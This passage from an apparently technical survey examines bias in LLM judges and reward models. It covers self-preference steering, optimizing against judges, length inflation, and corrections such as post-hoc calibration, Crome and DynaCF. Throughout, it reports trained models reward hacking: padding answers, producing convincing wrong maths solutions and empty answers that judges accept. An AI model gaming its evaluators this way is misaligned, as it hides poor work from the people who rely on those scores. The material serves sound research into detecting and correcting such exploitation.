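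Llama compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models supplied the gold labels. For one article about Edinburgh's trams, Llama chose its own summary, which dated the project to 2003 although the article gave no year. After steering, it chose GPT-3.5's summary, as the panel had.

In the main result, steering reversed up to 97% of the harmful choices. The table also shows how steering affected choices that the panel considered correct.

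| Method | Harmful choices of own summary reversed | Legitimate choices of own summary reversed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, blind | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, blind | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the gold labels | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always picked GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The averaged vectors came close to this, mostly replacing a preference for Llama's summaries with a preference for GPT-3.5's, regardless of which was better. The optimized vector separated harmful from legitimate choices better, but it reversed half of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary.

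Fine-tuning reversed fewer harmful choices and did much less damage. However, the researchers trained on all their examples of the three kinds, so these figures may not carry over to new summaries. (The figures for a prompt that warned the judge about its bias are hard to believe as published. The warning supposedly reversed none of the harmful choices and all of the legitimate ones.)

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unstable on correct choices. They suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations, or none that a single vector can capture. They also say that position bias interfered with the averaged vectors, even though they had discarded pairs where changing the order changed the verdict. So the experiment shows that a vector can change which summary the judge picks, but not that the vector represents authorship.

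The gold labels are least reliable in the harmful cases, where they matter most. When people checked 283 of the panel's decisions, they agreed with 84.7% in the legitimate cases but only 43.8% in the harmful ones. This is partly because a case counts as harmful only if the judge and the panel disagree, so the panel's mistakes are concentrated there. The overall agreement rate of 80.2% implies that only about 30 to 60 of the 283 decisions were harmful cases, too few to distinguish 43.8% from 50%. Measured against the human decisions, reversing 97% of the judge's choices in these cases may not have made it more accurate.

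## Optimizing against a judge to expose its biases

Optimizing answers against a judge can expose biases that researchers didn't think to test for, whereas editing an answer or changing its label requires them to choose a bias in advance. The researcher uses a model to search for answers that the judge scores highly, then measures their quality in some other way. If the judge's score rises while quality stalls or falls, the judge is probably rewarding something other than quality.

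The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to each prompt and the researcher keeps the one the judge scores highest. The alternative is to train the model with the judge's scores as rewards. Training can optimize further because it can produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

The judge's score alone is weak evidence, since it rises whenever the search works. The test depends on a gold measure, such as an answer key or human ratings, that must not be used in selection or training.

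### Early experiments with reward models

Collecting human ratings throughout an optimization run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large model.

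The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model usually writes (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

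Gao and colleagues did not examine length in these experiments, but they use it to explain how such a fall can happen. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and a search will then lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps. The study can't show whether the large model also overrates length, because it defines quality by that model's scores.

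Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target.

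| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

(The win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning.)

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The reward model had turned a slight preference for length in its training data into a strong one. Human raters had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question.

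The 2% figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% when the researchers penalized the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, which kept the lengths closer together. Neither figure shows whether the longer answers were better, because both come from the reward model's scores.

The win rates are not a reliable gold measure either, because they came from model judges, which Singhal and colleagues warn may also favour length. However, length bias in the evaluation can't fully explain the result of the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the model trained with this reward wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers by the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Training for length evidently changed something else about the answers, perhaps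 making them more descriptive.

### Best of 16 with a biased and an unbiased judge

A calculation shows why the rise in length proves so little. Suppose that a model's answers vary in quality and in length, that the two are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge gives length half the weight of quality:

judge's score = quality + 0.5 × length.

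The researcher draws 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

1. The variance of the judge's scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.12.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's score therefore rises by 1.77 × 1.12 = 1.97.
3. By a formula that Gao and colleagues prove for this case, the rise divides between quality and length in proportion to their shares of the variance, which are 80% and 20%.
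4. Quality rises by 0.8 × 1.97 = 1.58.
5. Length accounts for the other 0.39 of the score. Because it has half the weight, length itself rises by 0.79.

Now suppose that a judge is unbiased, so its score is the quality of the answer, and that longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.45 between length and quality. Selection raises quality by 1.77 and length by 0.45 × 1.77, which is again 0.79. A researcher who sees only the lengths and the judges' scores can't tell the two judges apart.

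A gold measure can, since quality rises by 1.58 with the biased judge and 1.77 with the unbiased one. But the researcher should apply it to all 16 answers, not just the winner, because a judge that makes random errors can also fall short of 1.77. The last column of the table shows such a judge, which has no length bias but has random error in its scores with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Length bias | No bias | No bias, random errors |
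|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and quality | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the judge's score, in its own standard deviations | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Rise in length | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rise in quality | 1.58 | 1.77 | 1.58 |

The judges in the first and last columns select answers of the same average length and quality. The cases differ in the correlation between length and quality among all the answers, which is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other.

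Quality also rises steadily with the biased judge, so a steady rise in the gold score doesn't prove that a judge is fair. With 1,000 answers per prompt instead of 16, quality would go up by 2.90 and length by 1.45. Quality would stall or fall only if something else changed, for example if very long answers became tedious.

### Self-play without an answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same model to write answers and judge them. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, marked its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The gold measure was accuracy against an answer key that was not used in training. The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

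After two rounds of training on the judge's rewards, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share that was correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. This control is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the gap to widen.

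Most of the final gap of 74 points was there before training. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am.

At the start, a was 0.21, f was 0.65 and m was 0.04, a gap of 51 points. Marking the untrained model's answers against the answer key would have revealed this gap. The search added the other 23 points by producing wrong answers that were harder to reject.

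A model judging its own answers might show self-preference, so Zhou also gave the answers to other judges. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
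| One judge from each family, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

All the judges became easier to fool, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. The rise was 20 to 25 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Part of what the model learned may therefore have been specific to judges from its own family, although Gemma had less room to rise.

Length doesn't explain the result either, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. Nor does lack of ability, since the judge could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. Seeing a plausible solution first apparently swayed its judgment. In a smaller test, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

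Zhou also tried best-of-16 selection on 120 programming problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as both author and judge and unit tests as the measure of correctness. The gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

This result is weaker evidence of a systematic bias than the self-play result, because selecting programs that the judge accepts picks up its random errors as readily as its biases. If the judge had accepted programs at random, at the same starting rate of about 47%, it would almost always have accepted at least one of 16. Only 27% of the chosen programs would have passed the tests, leaving a gap of 73 points. A separate test without selection provides stronger evidence. In that test, three judges from two families all accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times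 as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Does the judge or the policy set the limit?

Some researchers expect a model in training to exploit a judge faster when the judge's lead in ability over the model is smaller. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this against the alternative that only the judge's ability matters. (A different Wang led the work on rubric bonuses.) The experiment trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges had no answer key.

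The table shows results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. AUC, also measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
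| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

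Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC ended up accepting a smaller share of the wrong answers they had originally rejected (rank correlation −0.69). In a comparison Wang planned in advance, the 0.5B model fooled the 3B Qwen judge after about 26 steps, while the 1.5B model took about 90 steps to fool the 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its model (the judge's AUC minus the model's accuracy, both on a logistic scale), so the lead alone can't explain why it was fooled sooner. But the study can't formally separate the effect of the lead from that of the AUC, because with only two models being trained, the two measures mostly move together.

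The control runs matter to anyone using optimization to test for bias, because they help show whether a judge caused a model's failure to improve. With the answer key as the reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. It might not have improved much under any reward, so a flat accuracy curve for that model is not evidence against a judge. A fall from 33% to 2% is still evidence against a judge, because accuracy did not collapse under the answer key.

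The choice of gold measure can also hide the fact that quality has stopped improving. During the first 50 steps against the 3B judge, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 23 points when its answers were randomly sampled. When it always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy rose by 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had made the model give its usual answer more consistently without making that answer better. A researcher who tracked only the sampled answers would have seen quality appear to rise along with the judge's score.

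Models trained against Llama-3.2-3B began to introduce their final answer in a way that Wang describes as common in Llama models. We would expect this if the judge showed self-preference, favouring its own family's style. But formats also drifted under another judge, so the new wording may have spread for other reasons.

### Which weaknesses training finds

A search does not necessarily find a judge's largest weakness first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real attempt at a maths problem but that some judges mark as correct. The judges could see the right answer, unlike those in the two GSM8K studies. For each kind of answer, the researchers calculated its exposure:

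exposure = answers per training step × how often the model writes this kind × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them are of one kind, and the judge accepts that kind 60% of the time, the model gets about 3.1 rewards per step from it. If another kind makes up 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the model gets about 2.3. The model should learn to produce the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

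Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 36 main runs with seven judges. To make the patterns common enough to study, they first taught most of the models to produce them at known rates. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in six of the 12, and the model's tendency to produce a pattern did so in two. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct each time.

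In some runs, the first pattern was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often. The first failure a search reveals is therefore a poor guide to how a judge's weaknesses rank.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy on the model's ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. This result and Wang's finding that judges with a higher AUC were fooled less can both hold. The answers that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary wrong solutions, much like those used to measure the AUC, while the ones here were empty answers that hardly occur in ordinary data.

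The difficulty of the prompts also mattered. All the exploitation happened on problems that the model usually got wrong. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 65%. The judge accepts most answers to easy problems anyway, so an empty answer gains little by being accepted.

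### What carries over to new questions

A model can also learn to exploit a grader's errors even when they have no pattern. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. Measuring only the training questions would therefore show a large gap between reward and accuracy, although the grader favoured no feature. A gap that persists on new questions is much better evidence of a bias.

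Even then, the trained model gives a distorted picture of its judge. Yue and Vance measured how few rejections it takes to make a model stop naming the capitals of former states. They set a grader's verdicts on twelve correct training answers by hand and left its other verdicts unchanged. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions outside the training set. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected.

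The judge's own verdicts were less extreme than the behavior of the model trained on them. One OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day states. Someone who looked only at the trained model would conclude that the judge had almost no trouble with present-day states, even though it rejected nearly half of the correct answers about them.

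If a model's answers double in length when it is trained on a judge's rewards, the judge may still have only a mild preference for length. Optimization shows the direction of a judge's preference, but gives little indication of how many verdicts that preference changes on ordinary answers. It may not even show that the judge is biased. When Yue and Vance trained Llama with an OLMo judge on one set of factual questions, Llama's answers became twice as long, but it also correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

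### When the search finds nothing

Optimization can expose only biases toward features that the model in training can change. A model that writes answers doesn't control the order in which the judge sees them, so optimization can't reveal position bias. Bias based on authorship is also hard to expose, except through style.

Optimizing against a judge may miss a bias if the model being trained rarely produces the patterns that exploit it, even if it can. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, models that had never learned the 14 patterns produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Three of these models trained against one of the most vulnerable judges for 300 steps without exploiting it, while three models that had learned the patterns exploited the same judge every time.

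Chance also affects the result. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, using the same judge and method each time. Three runs inflated the judge's acceptance rate by 16 to 21 points and two did not inflate it at all, so a single run could have missed the problem.

A small gap between acceptance and accuracy can also come from a capable model rather than a good judge. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason at length, it solved about 84% of the problems, and the gap after self-play was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were too few of them to make the gap large.

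A researcher can make a null result more informative by planting a weakness in the judge and checking whether the search finds it. Lyu and colleagues did this with a judge designed to accept every answer that was not in the required format, and their model began to exploit it at step 150. Their search could therefore find a gross flaw within 300 steps, but it might not have found a slight preference for longer answers. Testing that would require planting a bias of about that size.

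## Correcting a judge and checking whether it becomes more accurate

To test whether a feature such as length biases a judge or reward model, a researcher can make the model less sensitive to that feature and compare its verdicts with gold labels before and after. The sensitivity was probably a bias if agreement with the labels rises, but if agreement falls, it was probably helping the judge find the better answer.

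Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model without retraining it. They fit a curve showing how its scores vary with length, then subtract the curve from the scores. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2.93 points, averaged over 33 reward models. So sensitivity to length lowered accuracy on RewardBench's pairs, on average. But the method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, which may be false for other pairs.

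### How the test set decides the result

Suppose a judge can settle 60 of 100 pairs by content and gets all 60 right. On the other 40, it picks the longer answer. After a correction makes it ignore length, it guesses on those 40 and gets 20 right.

| Test set | Pairs in which the longer answer is right, out of the 40 | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers tend to be long | 10 | 70 | 80 |
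| Complete answers tend to be long | 30 | 90 | 80 |
| Equal mix of the two | 20 | 80 | 80 |

Every row uses the same judge and correction. The correction helps on the first test set, hurts on the second, and seems to do nothing on the third.

Even the fall on the second test set doesn't show that the judge was evaluating the extra content. It picked the longer answer because it was longer, which happened to work on that set. This would stop working if a model in training learned to pad its answers.

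Some published tests resemble the first row. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained a reward model on pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, one of their accuracy tests used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on that test, so it can't show whether a correction went too far.

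RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, reports accuracy separately for three kinds of answer pairs. In Easy pairs the better answer also has the more appealing length or formatting, in Normal pairs the two answers match in style, and in Hard pairs the worse answer has the more appealing style. One leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its average of 70.1% doesn't show that it did worse than chance when style favoured the worse answer.

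### Removing length from every prompt

Singhal and colleagues balanced their training pairs by length to make a reward model less likely to favour long answers. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy at predicting human preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Length had evidently helped predict what the raters preferred. But the raters may have had a length bias too, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that longer answers were better.

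In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Splitting the reward into a length part and a quality part, then discarding the length part, also more than doubled it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites these results as evidence that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

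The effect carried over into training. A model trained with the balanced reward model wrote 125 tokens per answer, compared with 198 before training. GPT-4o preferred this model's answers in 25% of comparisons and those of a model trained with the uncorrected reward model in 45%. GPT-4o's own preference for longer answers could explain some of that gap.

Bu and colleagues propose giving length a weight that depends on the prompt. The model they trained this way won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. A bias toward longer answers in the judge, GPT-4o, can't explain this win, because its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens against its rival's 261. But the result comes from a single training run, without a margin of error.

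### Crome: teaching a reward model what matters

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to make a reward model sensitive to the causes of quality and indifferent to everything else. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

- **Better and worse versions.** Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
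- **Ties.** The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Two answers about tax law are equally useless to someone who wants a soup recipe, even if one is longer, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Category | Ordinary training | Crome |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.5% |
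| Chat-Hard | 63.6% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Across six combinations of base model and reward-model type, average accuracy was 5 to 17 points higher than with ordinary training. Accuracy on Chat fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all six.

These gains alone don't show that the ordinary reward model was biased, because training on better and worse versions also teaches a model more about quality. Two other results are more direct evidence about indifference. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of test items without changing their meaning, Crome beat an earlier data-augmentation method on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Models trained with ties also did better than one trained only on better and worse versions. But a reward model might learn to call off-topic pairs a tie while still favouring long on-topic answers.

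Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini to choose which attributes count as causes of quality. They assume that quality depends on these alone, so every other attribute, such as length or formatting, counts as spurious. They therefore don't have to list the spurious attributes, which is useful when nobody knows what a reward model might exploit. But if Gemini overvalues detail, its "better" versions will pass that preference on to the reward model. Crome also raised the average from 80.6% to 85.2% with Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, but both models come from Google and may share such preferences.

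### DynaCF: reducing the weight of suspect examples

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original training pairs but give some of them less influence. Before training, fixed rules produce edited versions of each preferred answer, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the reward model scores the original and edited versions. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one changes a lot, the method treats the pair as dependent on surface cues and lowers its weight:

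weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity).

Sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. For example, if the lead falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much.

The researchers trained two reward models on human preferences and tested them on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
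| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Style adds to the quality gap on Easy pairs and subtracts from it on Hard ones, so if DynaCF had only weakened the preference for style, accuracy should have risen on Hard pairs and fallen on Easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, fitting the logistic model of quality plus bias to the accuracies gives a rough estimate of 1.00 for the quality gap and 1.35 for the style bias before the correction, and 1.16 for both afterwards. By this estimate, about half of the improvement on Hard pairs came from recognizing quality better, and most of the style bias remained.

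Gains elsewhere were smaller. On RewardBench, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 4B model and 0.6 for the 8B model.

A failed correction doesn't prove that a feature was useful. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the 4B model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. When they kept the same edits but recalculated the weights throughout training, accuracy rose to 73.1%. They suggest that an untrained reward model has no settled preferences to measure, so the early weights suppress good examples.

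The researchers decided what counts as a surface cue when they wrote the editing rules. They check that an edited chat or safety answer shares at least 55% of its tokens with the original, but an edit that deleted the only warning from a long medical answer could easily pass this check. The reward model ought to react strongly to the missing warning, but DynaCF would then reduce the weight of that example. They acknowledge that edits may occasionally alter useful information.

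### Correcting one feature can change another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a correction can pass every test on fixed answers and still fail in training. A model can raise its reward through several features that tend to occur together, such as length and expressed confidence. If a correction makes one of them less rewarding, training may push the model towards another.

The proof uses a simplified case in which the features of an answer follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w be the weight on length that the correction removes, and β how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The correction then changes the average of any other feature by

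−(w / β) × (covariance of that feature with length),

where the covariance is among the answers the model wrote before training. True quality changes in the same way.

Suppose w/β is 0.5. If one model's longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.3 between length and quality, removing the length weight lowers quality by 0.15. If another model rambles on questions it can't answer, the covariance might be −0.3, and the same correction raises quality by 0.15. The reward model's benchmark results are identical in both cases. We couldn't predict the outcome even if we knew the true quality of every benchmark answer, because it depends on the answers of the model being trained.

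An experiment tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
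| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. The paper interprets this as pressure for longer answers becoming pressure for more confident ones. It cites earlier evidence that reward models favour confident answers, and that models hedge when unsure, which makes their answers longer.

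The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, though, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers also did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. It could instead have come from shorter answers containing fewer hedges.

The harm also depended on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 made answers shorter than before training, and the drop in trivia accuracy was within the margin of error. The clear harm appeared at a penalty of 8, which made answers 11% shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about penalizing length too heavily than about removing a length bias exactly.

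### Retesting a correction with best-of-64 selection

The same paper retested the correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and one model went from slightly favouring longer answers (+0.09) to favouring shorter ones (−0.23).

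Both results are possible because prompts differ. Suppose essay questions get long answers and high scores, while yes-or-no questions get short answers and low scores. Length and score are then correlated overall, even if length has no effect on the reward model's scores for answers to the same question. Subtracting the overall trend would then penalize longer answers to each question. Best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so it would start favoring shorter answers even when they are no better.

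The selected answers got significantly worse for two of the five reward models and better for two, according to length-controlled win rates. On grade-school maths, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The retest applied the correction at full strength without tuning it to each reward model, so a weaker version might have done better.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. It recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

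### The costs of correcting too little or too much

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, leaving a real bias in place rewards answers for the wrong feature, while removing a preference that tracked quality penalizes good answers. To compare the harm from these two mistakes, suppose a researcher takes the biased and unbiased judges from the earlier best-of-16 example and subtracts from each judge's scores the part that length predicts.

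| | Judge with a length bias | Unbiased judge, longer answers better |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality, uncorrected | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| Rise in quality, corrected | 1.77 | 1.58 |
| Rise in length, uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rise in length, corrected | 0 | 0 |

The correction gains 0.19 in the first case and loses 0.19 in the second. It stops answers from getting longer in both cases, so a researcher who checked only length would call both a success.

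A partial correction can help when a judge's preference is partly justified. Suppose a judge gives length a weight of 0.5 but would be most accurate with a weight of 0.3. Removing 40% of the weight gives the best result, while removing all of it makes the judge worse, because 0 is further from 0.3 than 0.5 is. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends trying a range of strengths whenever a full correction fails to improve quality. The full correction went too far if a partial one helps, but was probably removing useful information if no partial correction does.

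A reader can see that an answer is padded but may not realize that a short answer has left out a necessary warning. Checking for overcorrection therefore requires prompts for which a good answer has to be long.
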